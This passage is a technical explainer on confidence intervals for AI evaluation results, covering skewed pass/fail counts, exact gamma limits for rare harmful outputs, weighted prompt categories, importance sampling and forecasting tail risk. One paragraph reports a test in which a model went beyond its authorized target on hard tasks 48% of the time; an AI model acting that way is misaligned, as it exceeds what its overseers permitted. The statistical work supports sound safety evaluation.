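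If an outcome has a one-in-a-million chance and the normal curve assigns it a probability a thousand times smaller, it adds only 0.000007 to the divergence. Rényi divergences, a related family, can give such outcomes more weight. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of the average ratio of the true probability to the approximate one, and that of infinite order is the logarithm of the largest ratio.

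Fu and Li (2026), in *Central limit theorem in Rényi divergence for lattice random variables*, give the exact conditions under which these divergences from a binned normal shrink to zero. Let X be one item's result, shifted and rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For the largest ratio to approach 1, they require among other things that

E[e^(tX)] ≤ e^(t²/2) for every t.

The logarithm of the left side starts with t²/2 + γt³/6, where γ is now the skewness of a single item. If γ isn't zero, the inequality fails for small t with the same sign as γ. Among equally difficult pass/fail items, only those with a 50% failure rate satisfy it. For all others, the largest ratio grows exponentially with the number of items, even as the KL divergence goes to zero.

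Order 2 has a looser condition, with e^(t²) on the right side and a strict inequality for nonzero t. For pass/fail items, it holds only if the failure rate is between about 10% and 90%. So at a 3% failure rate, even the average ratio does not converge to 1 as the benchmark grows. The outcomes that cause this move farther from the mean as items are added. At a fixed number of standard deviations, such as the 1.96 of a 95% interval, the normal curve's tail probability still converges to the true one.

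## Which end of a normal confidence interval is too short, and by how much?

When failures are rarer than successes, the upper end of the Wald interval for the failure rate is too short and the lower end is too long. The interval for accuracy therefore doesn't extend low enough, and its lower limit overstates the worst plausible score. For 500 items that each fail 3% of the time, the Edgeworth expansion predicts that the true failure rate will lie above the 95% interval in about 4.6% of evaluations and below it in about 0.4%, instead of 2.5% each.

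The interval misses mostly by lying too low because the evaluator estimates the standard error from the same failures that are being counted. The long right tail of the failure count, on its own, would tend to make the interval miss by lying too high.

### A short bar after a lucky run

Take the 500 items again, with 15 expected failures. A run with 7 failures and a run with 23 are equally far from 15, but their error bars are very different:

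- With 7 failures, the estimated standard deviation of the count is 2.6, and the interval ends at 12.1. It misses the true value by almost three failures.
- With 23 failures, the estimate is 4.7, and the interval starts at 13.8. It contains the true value.

A lucky run lowers both the score's estimated failure rate and its estimated uncertainty. An unlucky run raises both, so its interval is usually long enough to include the true value.

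The Edgeworth expansion can include this effect. Let k be the failure count, m its expected value, σ its true standard deviation and Z = (k − m)/σ. The Wald interval replaces σ with the estimate σ̂ = √(k(1 − k/n)). Each extra failure raises σ̂² by about 1 − 2q, where q is the failure rate, so

σ̂²/σ² ≈ 1 + γZ,

where γ = (1 − 2q)/σ is the skewness of the count. Taking the square root gives σ̂ ≈ σ(1 + γZ/2). The studentized count, which is the deviation divided by the estimated standard deviation, is therefore

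T = (k − m)/σ̂ ≈ Z − γZ²/2.

T is below z when Z is below about z + γz²/2. Putting this cutoff into the earlier expansion adds γz²φ(z)/2, and the result is

P(T ≤ z) ≈ Φ(z) + γ(2z² + 1)φ(z)/6.

The factor is −(z² − 1) when the standard deviation is known and 2z² + 1 when it is estimated. At z = 1.96, these equal −2.8 and 8.7, so estimating the standard deviation reverses the effect of skewness and roughly triples its size.

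The true rate lies above the interval when T is below −1.96. The chance of this is about 2.5% plus 8.5γ percentage points, and the chance that the true rate lies below the interval is about 2.5% minus the same amount. For the 500 items, γ is 0.25, so the chances are about 4.6% and 0.4%.

Because z appears only as a square, the two changes are equal and opposite, so to this order the Wald interval's total coverage is exactly 95% however skewed the count is. For example, exact binomial calculations with 500 items and a true failure rate of 3.22% give 94.8% coverage, but the true rate lies above the interval 3.9% of the time and below it 1.3% of the time.

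These predictions have no explicit guarantee. Derumigny and colleagues bound the expansion's error only when the standard deviation is known, and they leave the case where it is estimated to future research.

### Three intervals for 15 failures

Wilson's interval avoids the estimated standard error. It contains every failure rate q for which the observed count is within 1.96 standard deviations of nq, using the standard deviation that q itself implies:

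|k − nq| ≤ 1.96 √(nq(1 − q)).

Solving for q gives an interval centered on (k + z²/2)/(n + z²), slightly closer to 50% than the observed rate.

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial tail probabilities. Its lower end is the failure rate at which the chance of k or more failures is 2.5%, and its upper end is the rate at which the chance of k or fewer is 2.5%. Brainder's *Confidence intervals for Bernoulli trials* gives the ends as quantiles of beta distributions, with parameters k and n − k + 1 for the lower end and k + 1 and n − k for the upper.

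The table shows all three intervals for 15 failures in 500 items. The last three columns are exact results for repeated evaluations at a true failure rate of 3%.

| Interval | Limits | True rate above | True rate below | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 1.50% to 4.50% | 6.7% | 1.0% | 92.3% |
| Wilson | 1.83% to 4.89% | 1.7% | 3.1% | 95.3% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 1.69% to 4.90% | 1.7% | 1.8% | 96.5% |

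The Wilson interval's tail errors are the chances of 7 or fewer and 23 or more failures from the earlier comparison with the normal curve. They follow the formula for a known standard deviation, so the Wilson interval errs in the opposite direction from the Wald interval and by about a third as much.

These differences can change a decision, such as whether the developer has shown that the harm rate is below 5%. With 500 prompts, the upper end of the Wald interval stays below 5% for up to 17 harmful outputs, compared with 15 for the other two intervals. A model with a harm rate of exactly 5% would pass 5.6% of the time with the Wald interval and 2.0% of the time with either of the others.

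An auditor who wants to prove that a safeguard fails more than 1% of the time has the opposite problem. Wald's lower end reaches too far down, so the auditor needs 12 failures with Wald, compared with 11 with Clopper–Pearson and 10 with Wilson. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the auditor makes a false accusation 0.5% of the time with Wald and 3.1% with Wilson. But if the true rate is 2%, the auditor detects the problem only 30% of the time with Wald, compared with 54% with Wilson.

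### The ripple from whole-number counts

The exact Wald error at the upper end is 6.7%, higher than the predicted 4.6%. The gap comes partly from smaller terms that the expansion omits and partly from jumps in coverage that occur because counts are whole numbers.

The Wald interval ends at 14.83 for nine failures and at 16.14 for ten. If the expected number of failures is between these values, the upper end is too low exactly when the model fails nine items or fewer. The chance of that falls from 7.3% to 3.8% as the expected number rises through this range, and averages 5.4%. Just above the range, the chance that the upper end is too low jumps back to 7.0%, because the interval for ten failures then also ends too low. Near a 3% failure rate, the lower end is too high about 1% of the time on average.

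Brown and colleagues give a sharper example. With 100 items, coverage falls from 95.2% at a true failure rate of 10.6% to 91.1% at 10.7%, because the interval for six failures ends at 10.65% and so includes only the lower rate. Nearly all of the change is at the upper end. The chance that the interval ends below the true rate rises from 3.9% to 8.0%, while the chance that it starts above the true rate stays at 0.9%.

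They attribute coverage errors to the discreteness of the counts and the skewness of their distribution. Discreteness matters more for two-sided intervals, but skewness can matter more for one-sided intervals, as Peter Hall showed in 1982. The coverage of every non-randomized interval oscillates somewhat, and a continuity correction doesn't fix the Wald interval's poor coverage.

### How far the interval should move

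The skewness error has a simple remedy for pass/fail items. Lengthening one end and shortening the other by the right amount is the same as moving the whole interval up by

σγ(2z² + 1)/6 = (1 − 2q)(2z² + 1)/6

failures. At 95% confidence, this is 1.45 × (1 − 2q), or nearly one and a half failures when failures are rare. It doesn't depend on the number of items.

The lecture notes *Second Order Accurate One-Sided Bounds* use the same 2z² + 1 term to correct a bound on any kind of average. *Evaluating alternative one-sided coverage intervals for a proportion* (2009) reports that Hall and later Tony Cai used Edgeworth expansions to build one-sided intervals for proportions. It describes these as harder to construct than two-sided ones because of the skewness.

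Moving the normal interval for 15 failures up by 1.36 failures gives 1.78% to 4.77%. The Jeffreys interval is almost the same, at 1.76% to 4.78%. It is the middle 95% of a beta distribution with parameters k + ½ and n − k + ½, where k is the number of failures and n is the number of items. Brown and colleagues recommend it, along with Wilson's interval, for 40 items or fewer.

We can compare the standard methods by how far they move the interval when failures are rare:

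| Interval | Upward shift, in failures |
|---|---|
| Wald | 0 |
| Jeffreys | 1.45 |
| Wilson | 1.92 |
| Agresti–Coull | 2.00 |

The Agresti–Coull interval is the Wald formula applied after adding two failures and two passes. Like Wilson's interval, it is shifted about half a failure too far, so Wilson's lower end is slightly too high and its upper end is slightly higher than it needs to be. The Jeffreys shift is correct at every confidence level, to the accuracy of the expansion.

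The Clopper–Pearson interval has the same shift as the Jeffreys interval but extends about half a failure further at each end. The extra length allows for failures coming in whole numbers and guarantees that neither tail error exceeds 2.5% for binomial data. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (Thulin, 2013) measures how much length this guarantee adds and how many more observations are needed to offset it. For 15 failures in 500, Clopper–Pearson is about 7% longer than Jeffreys, and the evaluator would need roughly 13% more items to match the Jeffreys length.

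Agresti and Min (2001) argue that with discrete data it is usually better to derive an interval from a single two-sided test than from two one-sided tests, the method Clopper–Pearson uses. The resulting intervals tend to be shorter, with coverage closer to 95%. This is good advice for someone who cares about both ends together, but a two-sided test controls only the total error, so the developer and the auditor would lose the guarantee for the end each needs.

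### How many failures are enough?

The expansion also shows how many failures make an uncorrected interval acceptable. Suppose each tail error must be within 10% of its nominal value, which for a 2.5% tail means between 2.25% and 2.75%. When failures are rare, γ is about 1/√m, where m is the expected number of failures. The Wald condition is then

8.46/√m ≤ 0.25 percentage points,

which requires m ≥ 1,144. For Wilson, 2.77 replaces 8.46 and the requirement is 122. Smaller tails need many more failures:

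| Nominal tail error | Failures needed, Wald | Failures needed, Wilson |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 1,100 | 120 |
| 0.5% | 4,700 | 740 |
| 0.1% | 13,000 | 2,300 |

These figures leave out the ripple. In its worst phase, it adds about 2.9/√m percentage points to the error, which raises the number of failures required for a 2.5% tail to about 2,100 for Wald and 520 for Wilson. With fewer than about 11 expected failures, the Wald formula gives a negative probability at the lower end, so the formula is useful there only for the direction of the error.

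For a given failure rate, the requirement translates into a number of items. These are the figures for a 2.5% tail, again without the ripple:

| Failure rate | Items needed, Wald | Items needed, Wilson |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 225,000 | 24,000 |
| 3% | 35,000 | 3,700 |
| 10% | 8,100 | 870 |
| 30% | 870 | 90 |

At a 50% failure rate the count is symmetric, so only the ripple and smaller terms remain.

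Textbook rules that require 5 or 10 expected failures are far more lenient. Brown and colleagues prove that among all cases with at least 10 expected passes and 10 expected failures, the lowest coverage is at most 92.6%, even as the number of items grows without limit. With a minimum of 5, it is at most 87.5%. The University of Auckland's *The 10% Rule for the formula for a Confidence Interval* also rejects such rules for confidence intervals, because they can perform very badly in either tail. It instead provides a table based on comparisons with exact intervals.

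A 10% tolerance is strict, and many evaluators would accept a tail error of 3% or 3.5% instead of 2.5%. The tail error at the upper end of the Wald interval is 3.5% at about 70 expected failures.

### Coverage in simulations

Three recent simulation studies measured coverage in settings that resemble AI evaluations. In all three, Wald and bootstrap intervals fail when one outcome is rare, but only one study reports which end fails.

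Bowyer and colleagues simulated 200 sets of results for each of 100 true accuracies, with 3, 10, 30 or 100 items per set. The Wald interval had 92.5% coverage at 100 items, and a bootstrap with 10,000 resamples also had coverage that was too low. Wilson's interval and a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior stayed close to 95%, while the Clopper–Pearson interval was wider than necessary.

This design can't detect a lopsided interval. An accuracy of 97% is as likely as one of 3%, and the Wald interval errs in opposite directions for the two, so the misses at each end are equal when averaged over all accuracies. The average also includes many middling accuracies, where the Wald interval works fairly well, so 92.5% understates the problem for a model that passes nearly everything.

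Arawjo chose harder cases for evalstats, a software package that selects statistical methods for AI evaluations. The simulations used 12 pass rates from 2% to 98%, seven of them within 10 points of 0% or 100%, with 2,000 runs per setting. Arawjo also drew small samples from real benchmark results and treated the score on the full benchmark as the true value. For pass/fail items, the nominal 95% intervals performed as follows:

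| Interval | Simulated coverage | Worst setting | Average width (points) | Coverage on real results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 20.9 | 95.8% |
| Jeffreys | 95.6% | 89.0% | 20.2 | 95.6% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 97.6% | 95.0% | 23.0 | 97.5% |
| Student's t | 83.7% | 16.6% | 20.5 | 91.5% |
| Wald | 82.6% | 16.6% | 18.2 | 90.6% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 82.5% | 16.6% | 18.3 | 91.0% |
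| BCa bootstrap | 82.4% | 16.6% | 20.1 | 90.5% |
| Bootstrap-t | 74.5% | 16.6% | 18.4 | 87.0% |

The main problem with the Student's t interval is that it is too short after a lucky run and too long after an unlucky one. On average, it is almost as long as Wilson's interval, but its coverage is 12 points lower. On the real results, it was longer than Wilson's, at 26.7 points compared with 24.6, and still had lower coverage.

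Wald coverage improved slowly as items were added, from 69.1% with 15 items to 91.3% with 100, while Wilson coverage was near 95% at both sizes. Arawjo recommends Wilson intervals for pass/fail items and advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items.

The study that examines the two ends separately is *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (Anglin, 2026), which covers text classification, where researchers check a model's labels against human ones. It simulated samples of 10 to 250 texts with true success rates from 50% to 95%. With 10 texts and a 95% success rate, the Wald interval contained the true rate 40.1% of the time and the percentile bootstrap interval 38.1%. Coverage fell no lower than 89% for the Wilson interval and 92.5% for the Agresti–Coull interval.

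When the percentile bootstrap missed, the lower end of the success interval was usually too high. The studentized expansion predicts the same direction of error for the Wald interval, for a similar reason. The percentile bootstrap takes the middle 95% of the resampled scores. When failures are rare, the skew in those scores moves the interval by (z² − 1)/6, or 0.47 failures, but it needs to move by 1.45.

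Anglin corrects this by adding one made-up success and one made-up failure to the data before resampling. This made misses about equally common at both ends in most settings, whereas adding two of each moved the interval too far. This is because, in the expansion, each added pair moves the interval by about one more failure. One pair gives a total shift of 1.47 failures, which is almost exactly right, and two pairs give 2.47.

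### Corrections that estimate the skewness

Two of the methods in Arawjo's table are supposed to correct for skewness, but they did no better than the plain Wald interval. The BCa ("bias-corrected and accelerated") bootstrap changes which percentiles of the resampled scores it uses, based partly on a skewness estimate calculated by leaving out one observation at a time. Bootstrap-t calculates T for each resample and uses the quantiles of those values in place of ±1.96. Both have good theoretical properties in large samples.

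These intervals break down because the sample may contain too few failures to reveal the skewness. If a model fails 2% of the time, only 18% of ten-item samples include any failure. In the other 82%, every resample is identical, so the intervals shrink to a point, as the Wald interval does. No correction based on the spread of the data can fix this. Five methods in the table have the same worst coverage, 16.6%, because they all fail on the same samples.

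Bootstrap-t also needs more than a few failures. If the original sample has k failures, a resample has none with probability about e^(−k), which is 37% for one failure, 14% for two and 5% for three. The standard error of such a resample is zero, so T is infinite. In all three cases, these resamples make up more than the 2.5% that determine the upper end of the failure interval, and software has to discard them or substitute another value.

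BCa works at smaller sample sizes. In Anglin's simulations, it had problems below 50 texts at a 90% success rate and below 75 at 95%, or about five and four expected failures, respectively.

The estimated correction can also be too small when scores allow partial credit. Suppose nearly all answers score between 0.8 and 1, but one in a hundred is a complete failure with a score of 0. About 37% of 100-item samples contain no complete failure. Scores in those samples look less variable and less skewed than they are, so the estimated correction is smallest in the samples where the interval needs the largest one.

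Arawjo's simulations with scores between 0 and 1 fit this account. BCa and bootstrap-t both had 91.8% coverage, hardly better than 91.4% for Student's t, and their coverage fell below 35% in their worst settings. A t interval calculated on the log-odds scale, with a fallback for samples with no spread, had 95.1% coverage, and 90.4% in its worst setting.

For pass/fail items, the failure rate determines the skewness, so it doesn't need a separate estimate. The Wilson and Jeffreys intervals both use this fact, and they remain sensible when the model fails only one or two items.

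### Do thousands of items make this unnecessary?

Bowyer and colleagues accept the normal interval for benchmarks of this size but prefer the alternatives. They argue that it is hard to know in advance how many items are enough, and that the alternatives are as easy to use and no worse in large samples.

For many scores, the Wald interval is good enough with thousands of items. It is always misplaced by about one and a half failures, which matters less as the number of failures grows. With 15 failures in 500 items, the misplacement is 18% of the distance from the estimate to either end. With 150 failures in 5,000 items, it is 6%, or less than 0.03 percentage points of accuracy. The tail errors in the larger sample are about 3.2% and 1.8%, and few leaderboard readers would notice the difference.

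Even thousands of items may not be enough for an accurate normal interval when failures are rare. A model that fails 0.2% of 5,000 items has only 10 expected failures, so its interval is more lopsided than the one for 500 items at a 3% failure rate, where 15 failures are expected. Evaluators also split large benchmarks into subjects or subtasks, and a separate interval for each part depends on the number of failures in that part. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) found in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* that reliable intervals needed from a few dozen to several thousand cases, depending on the metric and other features of the study. Metrics that give each class equal weight needed more cases than those that pool all the cases.

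The upper end of a normal interval can also be too short on a large benchmark when the confidence level is stricter. For 150 failures in 5,000 items, an upper limit with a nominal tail error of 0.1% has an actual tail error of about 0.19%. A developer who promises 99.9% confidence would be wrong almost twice as often as stated.

Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2002), in *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions*, compared the expected lengths of five intervals. The Wilson, Jeffreys and likelihood-ratio intervals were shorter than the Wald interval except when the true rate was near 0% or 100%. The Wald interval is shorter near those extremes, but its coverage is worst there.

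## What interval belongs on a count of rare harmful outputs?

If the evaluator draws prompts at random and the model answers each one once, the count of harmful outputs should have an exact interval, whose endpoints come from gamma distributions. When some categories of prompts have more weight than others, a related gamma interval is the safest approximation. Both intervals have a useful upper limit even when the count is zero.

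### No harmful outputs at all

Suppose a model answers 1,000 prompts and none of the outputs is harmful. The Wald interval then shrinks to a single point, 0%, but a model with a true harm rate of 0.2% would also produce no harmful outputs 13.5% of the time.

If each output is harmful with probability p, the chance of seeing no harmful outputs in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np) when p is small. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Solving e^(−np) = 0.05 gives np = 2.996, so the limit is about 3/n (the rule of three). With no harmful outputs in 1,000 trials, the limit is 0.3%. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is 3.69/n, because the 5% error is split equally between the two ends. A one-sided 99.9% limit is 6.9/n.

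OpenAI tested whether its models go beyond their authorized target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and the newer GPT-6 Astra did so in "0% of cases". The improvement is clear at any reasonable sample size, but how much risk could remain depends on the number of trials. Zero in 50 trials is compatible with a rate of up to about 6%, and zero in 5,000 with a rate of up to about 0.06%.

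A developer who wants to show that the harm rate is below 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 trials with no harmful outputs. A model with a tenth of that harm rate would fail this test 26% of the time, because a single harmful output fails it. If the developer decides in advance to allow one harmful output, the test needs about 47,400 trials, but the same model would pass 92% of the time.

### Exact limits from gamma distributions

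For rare outputs, the count X is nearly Poisson with some mean λ. The chance of x or more events is then exactly equal to a gamma probability:

P(X ≥ x) = ∫₀^λ t^(x−1) e^(−t)/(x − 1)! dt.

The right side is the chance that a gamma variable with shape x and scale 1 is at most λ. To prove the identity, differentiate the left side with respect to λ. The probability of exactly k events has the derivative

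e^(−λ)λ^(k−1)/(k − 1)! − e^(−λ)λ^k/k!.

When we add these up for k = x, x + 1 and so on, the negative part of each term cancels the positive part of the next, leaving only e^(−λ)λ^(x−1)/(x − 1)!, which is the gamma density at λ. The two sides of the identity therefore have the same derivative, and both are zero at λ = 0, so they are equal everywhere.

We can also derive this result from waiting times. If events occur at random once an hour on average, at least x of them occur within λ hours if and only if the xth arrives by then. The wait for the xth event is the sum of x exponential waiting times, which has a gamma distribution.

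The exact 95% limits for λ follow the same rule as the Clopper–Pearson interval, with Poisson tail probabilities instead of binomial ones. By the Poisson–gamma identity, the lower limit is the 2.5% quantile of a gamma distribution with shape x. The upper limit is the 97.5% quantile for shape x + 1, because x or fewer events means that event x + 1 has not occurred. Dividing both limits by the number of trials gives the limits for the harm rate.

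| Harmful outputs | Exact 95% limits | Wald limits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.69 | 0 to 0 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.57 | −0.96 to 2.96 |
| 4 | 1.09 to 10.24 | 0.08 to 7.92 |
| 10 | 4.80 to 18.39 | 3.80 to 16.20 |
| 20 | 12.22 to 30.89 | 11.23 to 28.77 |

With four harmful outputs, the Wald limits of 0.08 and 7.92 are both too low. If the true mean were 7.92, four or fewer would occur 10% of the time, so a mean of 7.92 can't be ruled out at the 2.5% level. If the true mean were 0.08, the chance of four or more would be less than two in a million, so the lower limit is far lower than it needs to be. With 1,000 trials, the exact Poisson limits on the rate are 0.11% and 1.02%, the same to two decimal places as the Clopper–Pearson limits.

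The identity is exact and uses a gamma distribution for the unknown mean, with a shape that depends on the count, whereas the plain gamma approximation describes the count when the rate is known. For example, the chance that a gamma variable with shape 10 is at most 4 equals the 0.81% chance of 10 or more events when the mean is 4. The poor fit of the plain gamma is therefore not a reason to reject gamma limits.

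### Prompt categories with unequal weights

Evaluators often test each category of prompts equally, even though users ask about some far more than others. Suppose 90% of a chatbot's traffic consists of general questions, 9% of medical questions and 1% of questions about chemicals. An evaluator runs 1,000 trials in each category:

| Category | Share of traffic | Harmful outputs | Contribution to overall rate |
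|---|---|---|---|
| General | 90% | 1 | 0.090 points |
| Medical | 9% | 5 | 0.045 points |
| Chemicals | 1% | 20 | 0.020 points |

The estimated harm rate for the chatbot's traffic is 0.155%. Each harmful output is weighted by its category's traffic share divided by the number of trials. One harmful answer to a general question adds 0.09 percentage points, as much as 90 harmful answers about chemicals.

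Epidemiologists have the same problem when they adjust disease rates for differences in age between populations. Fay and Feuer (1997), in *Confidence Intervals for Directly Standardized Rates*, extended the exact gamma limits to such weighted sums. For counts xᵢ with weights wᵢ, the estimated rate and its estimated variance are

y = Σwᵢxᵢ and v = Σwᵢ²xᵢ.

The limits are then

- lower: the 2.5% quantile of a gamma distribution with mean y and variance v
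- upper: the 97.5% quantile of a gamma distribution with mean y + w* and variance v + w*², where w* is the largest weight

A gamma distribution with mean M and variance V has shape M²/V and scale V/M. Adding w* allows for one more event in the category with the largest weight, just as the exact upper limit uses x + 1 instead of x. If all weights are equal, the formulas reduce to the exact Poisson limits.

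In the chatbot example, with rates in percentage points, y is 0.155, v is 0.008525 and w* is 0.09. The gamma distribution for the lower limit has shape 2.82 and scale 0.055. The gamma distribution for the upper limit has mean 0.245 and variance 0.016625, so its shape is 3.61 and its scale is 0.068. The gamma interval is 0.03% to 0.55%, and the normal interval is −0.03% to 0.34%.

The normal upper limit is clearly too low. The exact upper limit for one harmful output in the general category is 5.57, which alone corresponds to an overall rate of 0.50%. If the true harm rates equal the observed ones, the general category will produce no harmful outputs in 37% of evaluations, and in those evaluations the normal upper limit is almost always below the true overall rate of 0.155%. The limit therefore falls below the true rate in about 35% of all evaluations instead of the nominal 2.5%, even though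 the expected total is 26 harmful outputs.

Fay and Feuer simulated 500 combinations of weights and event rates, with 18 groups and ten expected events in total. Their gamma interval was conservative at both ends, and the upper end became more conservative as the weights became more unequal. Two existing methods, a rescaled Poisson distribution and a bootstrap approximation, gave upper limits that were too low when the weights varied a lot. The gamma intervals were on average 9.6% longer than the Poisson-based intervals and 11.6% longer than the bootstrap-based ones.

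The gamma interval's extra length can matter even when the total count is large. Fay and Feuer examined the rate of Down syndrome among fifth and later children in Michigan between 1950 and 1964, adjusted for the mothers' ages. The data contained 740 cases, but mothers under 20 had only 327 births and no cases. One case in that group would have raised the adjusted rate from 75.5 to 110.2 per 100,000 births. The two existing methods gave upper limits of about 84, while the gamma limit was 188.3. In a simulation with a plausible rate for the youngest mothers, the existing methods' upper limits were too low 16% and 20% of the time, while the gamma limit was never too low.

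### A shorter upper limit

Adding the largest weight can be more cautious than necessary. Tiwari, Clegg and Zou (2006), in *Efficient interval estimation for age-adjusted cancer rates*, divide the extra event equally among all J categories. Their upper limit is the 97.5% quantile of a gamma distribution with

mean Σwᵢ(xᵢ + 1/J) and variance Σwᵢ²(xᵢ + 1/J).

The lower limit doesn't change. For the chatbot, this reduces the upper limit from 0.55% to 0.45%.

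Tiwari and colleagues tested both versions on simulated deaths from tongue cancer in the 50 US states and Washington, DC. Both had at least 95% coverage, and the new version's coverage was usually closer to 95%. For Nevada, with 26 expected deaths, coverage was 96.4% with the old version and 95.6% with the new one.

The shorter interval is risky when the weights are as unequal as the chatbot's. If the evaluator finds no harmful outputs in any category, Tiwari and colleagues' upper limit is 0.18%, while Fay and Feuer's is 0.33%, or 3.69 times the largest weight. If all harmful outputs come from general questions and the true overall rate is just above 0.18%, the evaluator will find none 13% of the time, and the shorter interval will then miss the true rate.

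*Evaluation of four gamma-based methods for calculating confidence intervals* compares these intervals using simulations and US county death rates. Fay and Feuer's interval reached its nominal coverage in every test, although nobody has proved that it always will. The shorter interval nearly always reached its nominal coverage when the standard deviation of the weights was less than half their mean, but sometimes fell short when the weights varied more. In the chatbot example, the standard deviation is about 1.2 times the mean, so Fay and Feuer's interval is the better choice.

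Allocating the trials differently would help more than changing the formula. If the evaluator divided the same 3,000 trials in proportion to traffic, every harmful output would have the same weight and the exact limits would apply. At the observed rates, the evaluator would expect about five harmful outputs, and a count of five gives an upper limit of 0.39%. But only 30 trials would involve chemicals, too few to learn much about that category.

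### When a few prompts carry most of the risk

Prompts within a category can also differ in risk by orders of magnitude. The exact limits still hold if each prompt is drawn at random and answered once, but pooling repeated answers to the same prompts can make the upper limit far too low.

For example, suppose one prompt in 10,000 leads to a harmful output half the time and the others never do. The average harm rate is 0.005%. A random sample of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none of the dangerous ones. In that case, if the model answers each sampled prompt 100 times, the evaluator will see no harmful outputs in 100,000 answers. The rule of three applied to those answers gives an upper limit of 0.003%, which is below the true rate. Since the evaluator drew only 1,000 prompts, the correct limit is 0.3%, however many times the model answers each one.

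Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested five open-weight models on 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without trying to bypass the models' safety training. With one greedy answer per request, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. Across 10,000 sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

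Some of these could be false alarms, since a judge model that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of harmless prompts. Still, Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording could change the estimated probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimate rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. An interval for one exact wording is therefore of little use for predicting what will happen when users phrase the request differently.

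### Importance sampling

If harmful outputs are very rare, direct sampling is inefficient because nearly every sample is harmless. Importance sampling instead draws from a modified model that produces harmful outputs more often, and corrects for the change by weighting each harmful output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the modified one. The sum of these weights divided by the total number of samples is an unbiased estimate of the original model's harm probability, provided the modified model can produce every harmful output that the original can.

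In the ideal case, all the weights are equal. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times and the modified model does so half the time. Each harmful answer then has a weight of 0.0002, and 500 samples from the modified model give a standard error of 4.5% of the true probability. Sampling the original model directly would need five million answers for the same precision.

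Angell and colleagues achieved a much smaller but still useful gain. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and they report estimating probabilities around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The evidence is weaker for outputs this rare because the direct estimates used only 10,000 answers. At that probability, about 37% of sets of 10,000 answers contain no harmful answer, and the comparison left those cases out. The remaining direct estimates would average about 1.6 in 10,000, which is too high.

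The comparison is stronger at a probability of 1 in 1,000, where 10,000 direct samples should include about ten harmful answers. The exact 95% interval for that count is 0.048% to 0.184%. Angell and colleagues give the same interval, but with an upper limit misprinted ten times too small.

Unequal weights can make the error bar badly wrong. Suppose there are two kinds of harmful answer, and the original model gives each once in 20,000 times. The modified model gives the first kind half the time but the second only once in 10,000 times. The weights are 0.0001 for the first kind and 0.5 for the second. With 500 samples, there are two likely outcomes:

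| Answers of the second kind | Chance | Typical estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 0.005% |
| One | 5% | 0.105% |

The true probability is 0.01%, but the estimate is usually half that, with a normal 95% interval of about 0.0046% to 0.0054%. As with the Wald interval after a lucky run, a sample that gives too low an estimate also gives too small a standard error. The estimator is unbiased only because rare, very high estimates balance the many low ones.

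*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) proves that the estimated variance does not reliably show whether an estimate has converged. The estimated variance is likely to fall below any chosen tolerance by a sample size that doesn't depend on the actual distributions. An evaluator who relies on it could therefore stop too early, however difficult the problem is.

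Another check estimates how heavy the right tail of the weights is. According to *Challenges and Opportunities in High-dimensional Variational Inference* (2021), a reliable estimate usually needs an infeasible number of samples once the tail index k exceeds 0.7. The required number grows like exp(k/(1 − k)²), which is about 7 at k = 0.5, 2,400 at 0.7 and 490 million at 0.8. But the check uses only weights that appear in the sample, so it would most likely find nothing wrong in the example with two kinds of answer.

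*Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) describes the common remedy of capping the largest weights. This makes estimates more stable, but it can only lower an estimate of harm probability. With a cap of 0.01, the estimate in the example would settle near 0.005%, half the true value. A better remedy for a safety claim would be to choose a modified model that produces every known kind of harmful output reasonably often. Angell and colleagues search for a modified model that gives less variable estimates, and keep it close to the original by mixing the two models' probabilities. An evaluator can also keep a separate set of direct samples, whose exact upper limit doesn't depend on the weights.

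### Forecasting prompts that nobody tested

A developer may also want to know how likely the most dangerous prompt users send after release is to produce a harmful output. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates this from the most dangerous prompts in a smaller test. Jones, Tong and colleagues estimate each prompt's probability p of producing the harmful behavior, then convert it to a score, −log(−log p). Extreme-value theory, which describes the largest values in a sample, suggests that the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score often follows a nearly straight line at high scores. They fit that line to the ten highest scores and extend it to higher ones.

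Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p for the worst prompt by the same factor, where p is the prompt's harm probability. Suppose the most dangerous 1% of prompts have a harm probability of at least 1 in a million, and the most dangerous 0.1% have at least 1 in 10,000. Then −log p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of two thirds. Applying this factor again gives a forecast of e^(−6.14), or 0.2%, for the worst prompt in 10,000, and applying it once more gives 1.7% for the worst in 100,000.

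Small errors in the estimates grow as the line extends. If the second estimate were 3 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for the worst prompt in 100,000 would be 0.27%, about a sixth of the original forecast.

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. For comparison, they also fitted a normal curve to the scores of all the test prompts:

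| Result | Line through the ten highest scores | Normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the highest probability | 1.7 orders of magnitude | 2.4 orders of magnitude |
| Forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average error in the share of prompts above a risk threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 orders of magnitude | 3.3 to 4.0 orders of magnitude |

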